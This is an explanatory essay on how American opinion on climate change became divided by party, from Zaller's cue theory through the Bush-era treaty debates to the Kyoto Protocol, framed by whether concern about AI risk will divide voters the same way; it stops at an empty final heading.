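# How concern about climate change became partisan, and whether concern about AI risk will follow

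## What does it mean for a public issue to become partisan?

A public issue becomes partisan when you can predict fairly well what people think of it from the party they support. Climate change has become partisan in this sense in the United States. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) reports that by 2015, 89 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told Gallup that global warming would happen within their lifetime. A generation earlier, the two parties' voters had worried about the environment about equally. Concern about advanced artificial intelligence is now spreading among the same voters and politicians, and nobody yet knows whether it will divide them in the same way.

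The greenhouse effect is the warming that results when carbon dioxide and certain other gases in the atmosphere trap heat that would otherwise escape to space. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide, which strengthens the effect and raises the planet's average temperature.

AI risk is the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Concern about AI risk is narrower than general worry about AI, which also covers lost jobs, biased automated decisions and other problems. People focused on AI risk and people focused on these other problems don't always agree. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that when an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, researchers who study present-day harms attacked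 it for dwelling on speculative ones.

### Sorting and polarization

In a hypothetical survey of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 60 people in each party say the greenhouse effect worries them. When the survey is repeated some years later, 85 Democrats and 35 Republicans say so. The total is still 120 out of 200, so the national figure alone would show no change. But the party gap, the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who hold it, has grown from 0 to 50 points.

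An issue becomes partisan when people's views on it come to line up with their party, whether or not the average view changes. Political scientists call this partisan sorting. Polarization is a movement of opinion toward opposite extremes, and it can happen without sorting. Suppose that in each party, 60 of every 100 people are mildly uneasy about climate change and the other 40 are mildly doubtful. If the 60 came to expect catastrophe and the 40 came to call climate change a hoax, the country would have polarized, but the gap between the parties would still be zero.

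Researchers disagree about which of the two has happened to Americans in general. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, argues that Congress has both sorted and polarized, but that the public has mostly just sorted. He thinks the political middle is about as large as it was in the 1970s but no longer has a home in either party. Alan Abramowitz replied in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013) that sorting and polarization are "two sides of the same phenomenon" and that the trend reaches most of the public, well beyond activists. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) used national election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to track how closely people's views on an issue matched their party, and how closely their views on one issue matched their views on another. The first correlation rose substantially, while the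 second hardly moved. That looks more like people picking up positions from their party than like a public dividing into two coherent philosophies.

Mason (2015) argues that sorting has increased social hostility between the two sides more than it has made their positions extreme, so that people who agree on a fair number of issues still strongly dislike each other.

The 50-point gap in the example could have arisen in several ways. Perhaps 25 Democrats began to worry and 25 Republicans stopped. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and 25 worried Republicans swapped parties with 25 unworried Democrats. The second survey would show the same result either way. Over decades, deaths and new voters could also produce the gap. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell these explanations apart. Fiorina reports that the evidence so far suggests people more often adjust their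 views to fit their party than change parties to fit their views.

### How voters learn which side a position belongs to

Most people have no settled view on a technical question, so a party does not have to overturn one. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 1997 what the greenhouse effect was, Guber notes, 38 percent could not pick out "environmental danger" from a list whose other options were a new advance in agriculture and a new architectural style. People without a settled view can look to someone they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, commentator or party body about which position the voter's side holds.

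The best-known account of how cues work comes from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model* (for "receive, accept, sample"), boils the theory down to four axioms:

1. The more engaged a person is with an issue, the likelier that person is to receive messages about it, meaning both to come across them and to understand them.
2. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
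3. Whatever they have thought about most recently comes to mind most easily.
4. When a pollster asks a question, they answer by averaging whatever happens to be at the top of their head.

The first two axioms matter most for partisanship because a message changes a person's mind only if they receive and accept it. In an invented example, an attentive partisan hears 90 percent of political messages, and accepts 80 percent of those from her own side and 10 percent of those from the other. A message from her own leaders then has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent chance of persuading her, and one from her opponents has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent chance. An inattentive partisan hears 20 percent of messages. He also accepts 80 percent of those from his own side, but half of those from the other side because he often doesn't notice which side they come from. His chances of being persuaded are 16 percent and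 10 percent. So when the parties' leaders disagree, attentive voters on opposite sides quickly move further apart, while inattentive voters change their views little. When the leaders agree, attentive voters still move first, but all in the same direction.

In late summer 1971, while a Columbia University survey of political activists was under way, President Nixon, a Republican, reversed his administration's policy and imposed wage and price controls. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight, while Gallup found a rise of only about 10 points in the public as a whole. The comparison is rough because the wider public included many Democrats with no reason to follow Nixon. Democratic activists already tended to favor controls, so in this case a party cue closed a gap between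 the two parties' activists.

Another of Zaller's cases, opinion on the Vietnam War, is harder to explain without the model. Zaller (2012) recalls in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that between 1964 and 1966, the best-informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. A prominent pro-war message was reaching both groups, but a weaker antiwar message was reaching only the people paying the closest attention. If well-informed people had simply reasoned their way to opposite conclusions about the war, they should have drifted apart steadily.

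Later surveys show the same dependence on attention. In December 2007, when George W. Bush was running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. In December 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to. Both times, the gap was widest among the well informed. On climate, Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) found in Gallup polls that partisan sorting appeared only among people who claimed to understand the issue. In 2008, among the best-informed quarter of registered voters, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favored government action on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. It is hard to think of an argument that leads from a position on Iraq to one on global warming, or the reverse. Zaller concedes that data from a single point in time can't prove that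 cues caused this pattern, and he bases his argument on how many unrelated issues show it.

He has also withdrawn some of the original theory. The 1992 book described experts, including scientists, as the source of ideas that the parties passed down. He now thinks that interest groups and activists matter more. They work their way into the coalitions that choose a party's candidates and press those candidates to take up their cause. Drawing on work by Gabriel Lenz, he also accepts that many voters "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". A wide party gap in polls about a risk therefore shows that voters have learned their party's position, but it is little evidence of salience, which is how much attention an issue gets and how much weight voters give it.

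Leaders consider what voters will punish later when they choose their cues. John F. Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that the United States had no prayer of staying in Vietnam, but he believed that he couldn't let it fall to the Communists and still win re-election. Republicans had campaigned against communism since the late 1940s, and he expected the public to side with them on it. This is an example of issue ownership, the public's habit of associating an issue with one party. Owned issues are awkward for the other party, whose leaders can compete on them, try to change the subject, or oppose them outright. On the environment, a study of the House of Representatives in 1976, which Guber cites, already found a historical tendency for Democrats to be the more pro-environment party.

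### Politicians first, voters later

If voters take their cues from politicians, politicians should divide before voters do. Edward Carmines and Stimson developed this idea into a theory of "issue evolution" in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (1986), using racial desegregation as their case. In their account, members of Congress first begin to vote differently by party. Citizens then notice that the parties stand for different things, their feelings about the parties shift, and finally some of them change which party they identify with. The theory implies a lag during which an issue can look bipartisan in opinion polls even though the parties in Congress have already split on it.

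Abortion shows how long the lag can last. When the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationally in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, delegates to the two parties' conventions had already begun to diverge on the issue. Fiorina shows that ordinary Democrats and Republicans did not diverge until after 1992. Abortion is also a real-life version of the 200 imaginary voters, since the average American's view hardly changed in four decades. The General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, lists six circumstances in which a woman might seek an abortion, and throughout that period the public on average supported legal abortion in about four of them.

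When an issue is new, even politicians may not divide along party lines. Before abortion became a partisan issue in the California State Assembly, legislators split more by religious denomination than by party, according to *From Personal to Partisan*. Later, as the groups in each party's coalition changed, so did legislators' incentives, and some incumbents switched sides. Early cross-party votes on a new issue may therefore mean only that the parties have not yet taken positions on it.

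Abortion also provides evidence against the elites-first theory. *Before Reagan*, an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, finds that white evangelical churchgoers held conservative views on abortion before their leaders mobilized against it, and concludes that the public contributed more to the party divide than the theory allows. Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, followed the same voters from 1982 to 1997. Ideologically engaged voters, especially women, more often changed their party to match their opinion on abortion than changed their opinion to match their party.

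These objections seem right for abortion, but they probably don't apply to every issue. Nearly everyone has an opinion on abortion and keeps it; in one panel that Zaller discusses, only nine of 935 people lacked one in 1982. When voters already have firm convictions, parties have to adapt to them to some extent. Politicians and activists have far more room to decide which side an issue belongs to if a third of the public might not even know what it is.

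### Three things "bipartisan" can mean

Politicians of both parties can agree that a problem exists, that the government should study it, or that someone should bear a cost to solve it. People call all three "bipartisan," though each requires much more of a politician than the one before. Saying that a problem exists commits nobody to anything. Research takes some public money but annoys few people. Accepting a cost means naming who will pay, whether through a tax, a limit on what a company may do, or higher consumer prices. Those who would pay then have a reason to organize against it.

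Poll questions differ in the same way. Guber cites research from 1998 in which liberals and conservatives reported very similar levels of worry about environmental problems but diverged on policies such as more government spending or higher taxes. A survey showing equal worry in both parties is therefore good evidence of the first kind of agreement but weak evidence of the third.

Political parties sometimes agree even on policies that impose costs. In 1970 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and only one member of the House withheld support. Four years later, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale warned that this agreement would not last. They expected that business would not willingly accept the expense and regulation, and that legislators would stop deferring to public enthusiasm once it cooled. Guber judges that they were right, because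 support for environmental protection had always been more widespread than strong.

### Why Washington needs votes from both parties

Under the rules of Congress, a party gap among voters makes it harder to pass laws. For most bills, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate before the Senate can hold a final vote, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Approving a treaty takes two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

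Budget bills are the main exception, because a procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority of the Senate pass them. Reconciliation suits taxes and spending, but regulations on power stations or AI developers will seldom qualify, so a party acting alone can subsidize much more easily than it can regulate.

In both surveys of the 200 voters, 60 percent are worried. But a Republican senator who supplies the sixtieth vote has most of her party's voters behind her in the first survey and only 35 in 100 in the second. In the second case, her support is probably even lower in a primary, because Fiorina finds that sorting increases with political involvement, and people who vote in primaries and give money are more involved than most. She may need their support to keep her seat, even if the country as a whole agrees with her.

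A president can get around some of this with executive orders and agency rules, but the next president can start undoing them on the first day in office.

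## How much did Republicans and Democrats agree on climate between 1988 and 1992?

On 31 August 1988 George H. W. Bush, Ronald Reagan's vice president and the Republican candidate to succeed him, gave a speech about the environment at Lake Erie Metropark in Michigan. He said that people who thought the country was powerless against the greenhouse effect were "forgetting about the White House effect," and that as president he intended to do something about it. *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* (Waldman and Hulac, 2018) quotes his promise to hold a global conference on the environment at the White House in his first year and to invite the Soviets and the Chinese. He said the conference would discuss global warming, the oceans and tropical forests, "and we will act."

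In the summer of 1988, drought ruined crops across the Midwest, smog settled on eastern cities, and used syringes washed up on New York beaches. TIME's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here's What Changed* recounts that in June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming was "already happening now" and that he was highly confident the greenhouse effect was the cause. Most of his colleagues were less certain. Five years later, Justus and Morrissey wrote in *Global Climate Change* (1993), a briefing for Congress, that the climate's natural variability still kept the vast majority of experts from saying beyond a reasonable doubt that they had detected human-caused warming. But Hansen's testimony and the weather together put the subject on television. In an earlier speech in Seattle, which the Environmental Law Reporter printed as *George Bush on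 the Environment* (1988), Bush had mentioned the greenhouse effect only in a list of international problems. By the end of August he was calling 1988 "the year the Earth spoke back."

Most of the Lake Erie speech was about other kinds of pollution. Bush promised "zero tolerance" for toxic polluters, a ban on dumping waste in the ocean by 1991, and no net loss of wetlands. On acid rain, he said that "the time for study alone has passed" and promised to cut sulfur dioxide by millions of tons by 2000. Acid rain forms when sulfur and nitrogen oxides from power stations and cars mix with water in the air. His main remedy for global warming was more nuclear power. *Bush Vows 'Zero Tolerance' of Environmental Polluters* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) noted that he was vaguest about who would pay. His campaign would not say how fast he would cut acid rain or at whose expense, and an adviser said he had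 been careful to pick ideas that would not add to the federal deficit.

### Why a Republican ran on the environment

Bush's environmental record was a political weakness. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that grades politicians, had given him a D and his Democratic opponent, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, a B. Bush had chaired Reagan's task force on cutting regulation, and in 1981 he had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider relaxing its limits on lead in gasoline. Republican pollsters told the Los Angeles Times (*Bush Seizes Initiative*) that he needed to "inoculate" himself against the charge that he catered to polluters. The day after the speech, he went to Boston Harbor, one of the dirtiest in the country, and blamed Dukakis for its pollution. His campaign had borrowed the idea from California, where the Republican governor had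 won re-election in 1986 after attacking his opponent over pollution in Santa Monica Bay.

Dukakis, meanwhile, said so little about the environment that conservation groups complained. He was trying to win back conservative Democrats who had voted for Reagan, and his advisers saw nothing in the polls to suggest that these voters cared much about it. One adviser said that campaigning on it would be "preaching to the choir." As a result, Bush raised the subject and Dukakis avoided it, even though Democrats had the better reputation on the environment. Such a reputation usually helps voters tell the parties apart, but in this campaign it gave each candidate a reason to blur the difference.

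Bush and Dukakis differed little on global warming. In *Mike Dukakis on the Environment* (1988), Dukakis said it needed international action and promised to call a world summit immediately. Both candidates again said they wanted an international conference when they answered a League of Conservation Voters questionnaire, according to the Los Angeles Times summary, *Candidates Give Their Views on Environmental Problems*. Bush also proposed alternative fuels, and Dukakis proposed banning more uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that trap heat and destroy the ozone layer. They disagreed most sharply over nuclear power. Dukakis opposed new commercial reactors until engineers had safer designs and somewhere to put the waste.

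Dukakis's program would have set national standards for the two pollutants that cause acid rain but not for carbon dioxide, and it called for more natural gas and "clean coal." He attacked Bush's sincerity in the Lake Erie speech but did not criticize the promise itself. "Talk about an election-year conversion," he said. George Mitchell, a Democratic senator from Maine, asked where Bush had been for the previous seven years.

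A voter who followed the campaign closely would therefore have heard leaders of both parties treat the greenhouse effect as real and serious. Bush told his audience that environmental issues "know no ideology." In Zaller's model, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans move in the same direction when their leaders agree.

### The ozone treaty

Both parties had recently supported costly limits on industry to fix a different problem in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from radiation that causes skin cancer. It limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foams and solvents. Countries that joined had to freeze production, cut it by 20 percent by 1994, and by another 30 percent by 1999. In March 1988 the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 after two minutes of debate (Los Angeles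 Times, *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*).

Republicans had already had this debate in private. The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed the additional 30 percent cut, which the State Department and the EPA wanted. In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out skeptical of regulation, estimated that the freeze and the first cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits worth roughly 100 times the cost. It estimated that the additional cut would save another 78,700 lives, and that cut also seemed worth the money.

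On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Six days later he initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Historians don't know exactly what decided him, but the economists' figures and pressure from Secretary of State George Shultz probably both helped. The administration kept the decision quiet, so Republican voters heard little of the quarrel and instead heard a conservative president praise an environmental treaty.

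This cost was easier to accept than the cost of limiting carbon dioxide would have been. The CFC industry was small, and Du Pont and Dow had already decided to withdraw the chemicals, which Bush applauded in his Seattle speech. American producers also had a reason to want a treaty. Without one, the courts would probably have compelled the EPA to impose cuts on them but not on their foreign competitors. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from every car, furnace and coal-fired power station. The ozone vote shows that senators of both parties would accept the expense of a global environmental treaty in 1988, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have accepted on climate.

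### Bills that nobody had to vote on

By then, members of both parties were introducing bills on the greenhouse effect itself. The Wilson Quarterly (1988) named two senators who had done so, Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican. Each called for energy conservation, more research and tighter environmental regulation. In the House, Claudine Schneider, a Rhode Island Republican, introduced the Global Warming Prevention Act, which republicEn's *EcoRight Speaks Season 5 Episode 5* describes as one of the first comprehensive climate bills. In *Changing Our Ways or Changing the Earth's Climate*, Schneider (1989) recalled sitting in a House committee during the 1988 heat wave while scientists asked members to imagine summers with nearly three months of days above 90 degrees.

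Newt Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi, who later became Republican and Democratic Speakers of the House, both cosponsored the 1989 version of her bill. *Gingrich Cosponsored 1989 Climate Change Bill With Pelosi* (Koenig, 2011), an article in a right-wing magazine, presented this as news that would hurt Gingrich with Republican voters. But a cosponsor only adds a name to a bill, and this one never got out of committee, so Gingrich never had to vote for it or explain to anyone what it would cost them.

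Both parties went further on research. The Reagan administration backed the 1988 creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. In 1989 Bush set up a research program that now spans 13 federal agencies. In 1990 he signed the Global Change Research Act, which requires the government to publish a national assessment of climate change every four years. He asked Congress to raise the program's budget by 60 percent, to more than $1 billion for 1991.

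People who disagreed about nearly everything else on climate could support research. Those who feared global warming wanted to know how bad it would be, and those who doubted it could expect research to confirm their doubts, or at least to take time. In 1992 Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, told the Senate that there was no conclusive evidence of significant long-term warming, and in the same speech he praised Bush for spending so much on studying it.

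### The promised conference

Bush held his conference, the White House Conference on Science and Economics Research Related to Global Change, on 17 and 18 April 1990, about three months after his first year in office ended. At Lake Erie he had said that governments would talk about global warming and then act. In his opening remarks (*Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference on Science*, 1990), he described two scientists he had seen on a Sunday talk show. One thought the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the 21st century. The other saw no sign of rapid change and warned against wrecking the economy over a warming that would never come. "Two scientists, two diametrically opposed points of view," Bush said, and he concluded that the world needed more facts.

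He seems to have known how this sounded. The next day, in *Remarks at the Closing Session of the White House Conference on Science* (1990), he insisted that the climate debate was "not about research versus action." He said that policies already under way would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 15 percent in ten years. These were phasing out CFCs, cleaning up the air and planting trees, which his administration had adopted for a range of environmental reasons. Officials called the approach "no regrets," meaning that the government would do only what was worth doing even if the planet never warmed.

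The 15 percent depended partly on CFCs. Because CFCs trap a great deal of heat, the government could count the phaseout it was already carrying out under the Montreal Protocol toward its climate record. According to Justus and Morrissey, a UN report cast doubt on this accounting in October 1991. CFCs destroy ozone, which is also a greenhouse gas, so the cooling from the lost ozone might cancel out the warming from the CFCs. If so, phasing out CFCs would do little to offset rising carbon dioxide.

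Bush continued to talk about climate change after the election. In Montana in September 1989, he promised that the United States would "take the lead internationally" on the environment, according to Earth Island Journal's *Remembering George H. W. Bush's Early Call for Climate Action*. In February 1990 he addressed the IPCC. At the close of the April conference, he said he would encourage an international climate convention, but only "if a decision is made that environmental action is needed" to reduce emissions.

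### The argument inside the administration

Bush's officials disagreed about how seriously to take climate change. A senior State Department official wrote in 1989 that if the predictions came true, the consequences for every nation would be "profound." Secretary of State James Baker told the IPCC early that year that governments could not wait until they had resolved every uncertainty before acting. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, wanted the president to do more.

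John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, took the other side. He ran simple climate models himself and said the scientists were wrong. In 1989 Hansen complained that the White House budget office had softened his conclusions before he presented them to a Senate committee led by Al Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee. Hansen told Waldman and Hulac that Sununu had misled Bush about the science and pushed him "in a very bad direction."

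Reilly remembers it more as a matter of votes. He gave his account to Scientific American for *Bush Had a Lasting Impact on Climate and Air Policy*, published after Bush's death in 2018. At a 1989 summit of the leading industrial democracies in Paris, environmental groups attacked Bush for refusing to commit to "stabilization," a promise to stop emissions from rising. Bush then used much of his political capital on amendments to the Clean Air Act, signed in 1990, which forced power stations to cut the pollution behind acid rain. He "got really nothing for it," Reilly said. Environmentalists still saw him as Reagan's vice president, and he came to believe that doing more would lose him support among Republicans without winning over anyone else. Reilly added that the people around Bush had decided this long before.

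Both men had lost the argument and were looking back almost three decades later. They may both be right, since Sununu could have given Bush bad advice about the science and accurate advice about the politics. But Reilly's account explains more of what happened later, because the administration kept refusing emission targets for the rest of Bush's term, even after Sununu resigned as chief of staff in December 1991. Reilly also describes a problem that any politician faces on an issue voters associate with the other party. Bush had annoyed part of his own coalition over acid rain and gained little credit from the voters who cared most about it.

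### A treaty without binding limits

Governments began negotiating a climate treaty in earnest after the IPCC's first report in 1990. The main question was whether to include "targets and timetables," a fixed limit on each country's emissions and a date for meeting it. Most industrialized countries had pledged to stabilize their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000. According to Justus and Morrissey, the United States and a number of developing countries consistently opposed binding targets. American officials argued that nobody knew how severe warming would be, which measures would prevent it, or what those measures would cost. They also doubted that other governments would keep their promises once money was short.

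The Americans largely got the treaty they wanted. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro on 12 June 1992. It obliged countries to count their emissions, draw up national plans and report on their progress. Industrialized countries were to report on their policies "with the aim of returning" to 1990 emission levels. A month earlier, Clayton Yeutter, who coordinated the administration's position, had assured a congressional committee chairman that the negotiators had chosen the word "aim" carefully and that it committed the United States to nothing.

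The administration forecast that its existing plans would leave emissions in 2000 between 1.4 and 6 percent above the 1990 level, close to the target. If officials believed that forecast, they objected more to being obligated to meet the target than to the reductions it would require over the next few years.

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 September, and the Senate took it up on 7 October. The presidential election, in which Gore was the Democratic candidate for vice president, was less than four weeks away. The record of the debate, the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), contains statements by four Republican and five Democratic senators. All nine supported the treaty, but for nearly opposite reasons.

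The Republicans liked the treaty because it set no limits on emissions. McConnell called targets a "tragic mistake" that would give Europe an advantage over the United States, which relied on coal. Trent Lott of Mississippi cited a study for the Commerce Department in which a carbon tax large enough to hold emissions at their 1988 level would eliminate more than 560,000 jobs and reduce output by $92 billion. He also pointed out that carbon dioxide was harder to control than sulfur dioxide because it comes from millions of homes, vehicles and small businesses. Alan Simpson of Wyoming read letters and press reports into the record to show that everyone at the talks had understood that the treaty contained no commitment. Larry Craig of Idaho argued against targets by quoting Gore, who had said in April that even if the industrial countries halved their emissions, growth in the developing world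 would send the global total far higher by 2030.

Democrats supported the treaty as a start but complained that it set no limits. Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted governments to begin negotiating binding targets at once. He cited the National Academy of Sciences' conclusion that the country could cut its emissions by 10 to 40 percent at very low cost. Max Baucus of Montana said that the country was "playing roulette with the planet." Gore called the administration the "single largest obstacle to progress" in the negotiations. Joe Biden of Delaware, recalling Bush's Lake Erie speech, said that the White House effect had proved powerful, but that Bush had used it to impose his wishes on more than 150 countries and do the opposite of what he had promised.

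Before the vote, McConnell also obtained Pell's public assurance that the Senate would have to approve any later president's attempt to read the treaty as a binding commitment to targets. A future president who wanted binding limits by treaty would therefore need the support of two thirds of the senators again.

After the speeches, Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, asked for a "division" vote, in which senators stand to be counted and the clerk records no names. The presiding officer announced that two thirds had voted in favor. The record doesn't include the count, so the vote may not have been unanimous, but the lack of a roll call suggests that nobody expected it to be close. Even the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gases, had endorsed the treaty the month before.

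### Would either party have accepted a cost?

The Senate debate is only weak evidence that the parties had already divided over binding limits, with Democrats for them and Republicans against, because it comes from nine senators speaking in the last weeks of an election campaign. A 1992 vote on the Global Climate Protection Act suggests the division was less clear. The act tried to commit the United States to specific cuts before the Rio summit. It lost by 309 votes to 125, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Climate Protection Act* (1992). The vote must have been in the House, because the Senate has only 100 members.

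Republicans held about 167 House seats at the time. Even if all of them voted no, at least 140 Democrats must have done the same, more than half of the party's House members. Some may have objected to the timing or drafting rather than to limits themselves. Still, it is hard to find a majority for binding cuts in either party.

The bipartisanship on climate that people remember from 1988 to 1992 was real but limited. Leaders of both parties said that the greenhouse effect was a serious problem, though by 1992 some Republican senators were openly disputing the evidence. Both parties funded research, but they did not agree to impose costs on anyone to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, even though both had just done so to address ozone depletion and acid rain. The agreement lasted partly because Congress kept putting off the decision on whether to require costly cuts in carbon dioxide.

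In April 1993, six months after the Senate approved the treaty, the new Democratic president, Bill Clinton, announced that the United States would return its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. McConnell, Lott, Simpson and Craig had voted for the treaty because it did not require that.

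## When did the parties divide over climate?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress voted differently on the environment long before they voted on global warming. The longest record of this comes from the League of Conservation Voters, the group that gave Bush a D in 1988. Each year the League picks a set of votes and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often the member took the side it favored. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) charts these scores from the 1969–1970 Congress onward. Democrats scored higher on average from the start, whereas abortion and gun control hardly divided the parties in Congress when those issues were new.

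The early gap was modest. Many Democrats from the South and West voted against the League's wishes, some northeastern Republicans voted with it, and most members of Congress had mixed records. In 1980 the House figures were 54 percent for Democrats and 37 percent for Republicans, according to EHN (2021), an environmental news site. That 17-point gap existed eight years before Bush spoke at Lake Erie. Republican leaders took a clearer side under Reagan, who allied himself with the "Sagebrush Rebellion," a western movement against federal control of land. Karol notes that the parties' platforms moved further apart on the environment after him.

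By 2016 House Democrats were voting with the League 94 percent of the time and House Republicans 5 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*. In the Senate the figures were 96 and 14 percent. *The rise of environmental polarization in Congress* (Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens, 2024) fits separate trend lines to the parties' average scores before and after 1990 and finds that the parties diverged faster in the later period. This is consistent with Karol's description of the change as gradual, with no sudden break in either chamber. Because the 2024 paper splits the scores at 1990, its trend lines can't show whether the divergence sped up in 1988, in 1990 or after the 1994 election.

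The parties also came to represent different places during these decades, as the white South turned Republican, and this alone could have widened the gap between their scores. Karol tested this by comparing senators in states that had one from each party. Although each pair represented the same voters, the gap between them was about as large as the gap between the parties in the whole Senate, and in a few Congresses it was larger. Lueck and colleagues compared seats that Republicans barely won with seats that Democrats barely won, since their voters were probably much alike. Electing the Republican lowered the score by about 39 points in the House and 50 in the Senate.

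The scores are an imperfect measure of division over climate because they cover many other subjects, from air quality to the management of public land. The League also chooses which votes to count, and it overwhelmingly supports Democrats, as Cama (2024) points out in *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard*. If it prefers votes that separate its allies from its opponents, the gap will look wider than it would on a random sample of votes. The choice of votes could hardly account for a rise from 17 points to 89, but these weaknesses mean the scores can't show when the parties divided over climate. Only votes on climate itself could show that, and Congress held few of them.

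### The energy tax of 1993

In February 1993, Clinton asked Congress to tax fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax would have helped him keep a promise he made two months later to return emissions to their 1990 level. The proposed rate was 25.7 cents per million BTUs for most energy and 59.9 cents for oil, or about 7.5 cents per gallon of gasoline. The administration expected the tax to raise about $70 billion over five years and wanted the money mainly to reduce the federal deficit.

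The tax was a crude climate policy. It would have applied the same rate to coal and natural gas, although coal releases nearly twice as much carbon dioxide for the same amount of heat. It would also have applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which release almost none. A carbon tax would have fallen hardest on states that mined or burned coal, which gave the administration a political reason to tax heat instead.

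Industries and their representatives asked for relief anyway, and many got it. Ethanol and the electricity used by aluminum smelters were exempt from the tax, and heating oil and farm fuel were exempt from the higher rate on oil. These exemptions reduced the revenue and encouraged others to ask for their own.

In May the House passed the budget bill that contained the tax by 219 votes to 213. No Republican voted for it, and 38 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, the tax went to the Finance Committee, where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by only 11 to 9. David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support it, and his vote was enough to stop it. The administration settled for a 4.3-cent-per-gallon increase in the motor fuel tax. House Democrats had voted for an unpopular tax that the Senate then dropped, and members of Congress later called this getting "BTU'd."

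The House vote is weak evidence of a party split over the cost of using fossil fuels. Republicans were voting on a whole budget that raised several taxes, and they would probably have opposed it without the energy tax. Democrats killed the tax, and the dispute within their party was between regions that produced or relied heavily on fossil fuels and regions that didn't.

In November 1994 Republicans gained more than 50 seats in the House and eight in the Senate, which gave them control of both chambers and their first House majority in 40 years. Voters had many reasons for turning against the Democrats, including Clinton's health plan and a ban on some guns, so the result is weak evidence of their views on energy or climate. But it let Republicans run the committees and decide which bills came to a vote. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*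 (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) treats the election as the end of the period in which Clinton and a Democratic Congress might have acted on climate. In the Senate debate of 1992, most Republican speakers had concentrated on the cost of binding limits, but the new Republican leaders soon began to attack climate science itself.

### A unanimous vote and a treaty without one

The next important Senate vote on climate was unanimous. In Berlin in 1995, governments including the United States had agreed to negotiate emission limits for industrialized countries, with no new commitments for developing ones. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing such a treaty. The resolution's sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

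In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, senators said that the United States should not sign any climate agreement in either of two cases:

- The agreement would limit the emissions of industrialized countries without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period.
- The agreement would seriously harm the American economy.

They also asked the president to send any such treaty to the Senate with a detailed account of the laws it would require and what it would cost.

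The resolution had no legal force, but Clinton could see from it how the Senate was likely to vote. The party gap on this vote was zero, although Democrats and Republicans had been voting differently on environmental bills for more than a quarter of a century. The wording helps explain the unanimity because, as with the climate treaty in 1992, senators with very different hopes could support it. Those who wanted China and India to join a stronger treaty could vote for it, and so could those who wanted no treaty at all. Democrats from mining and manufacturing states also had the same reason as Republicans to worry about competitors who would face no limits.

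Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It required the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and it set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998, but the president said he would not ask for the Senate's approval until important developing countries agreed to take part. Approval would take a two-thirds vote, and 95 senators had already objected to a treaty like this one. Clinton never sent it to the Senate, so there is no roll call from which to measure how far apart the parties were on it.

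### What happened to voters in the autumn of 1997

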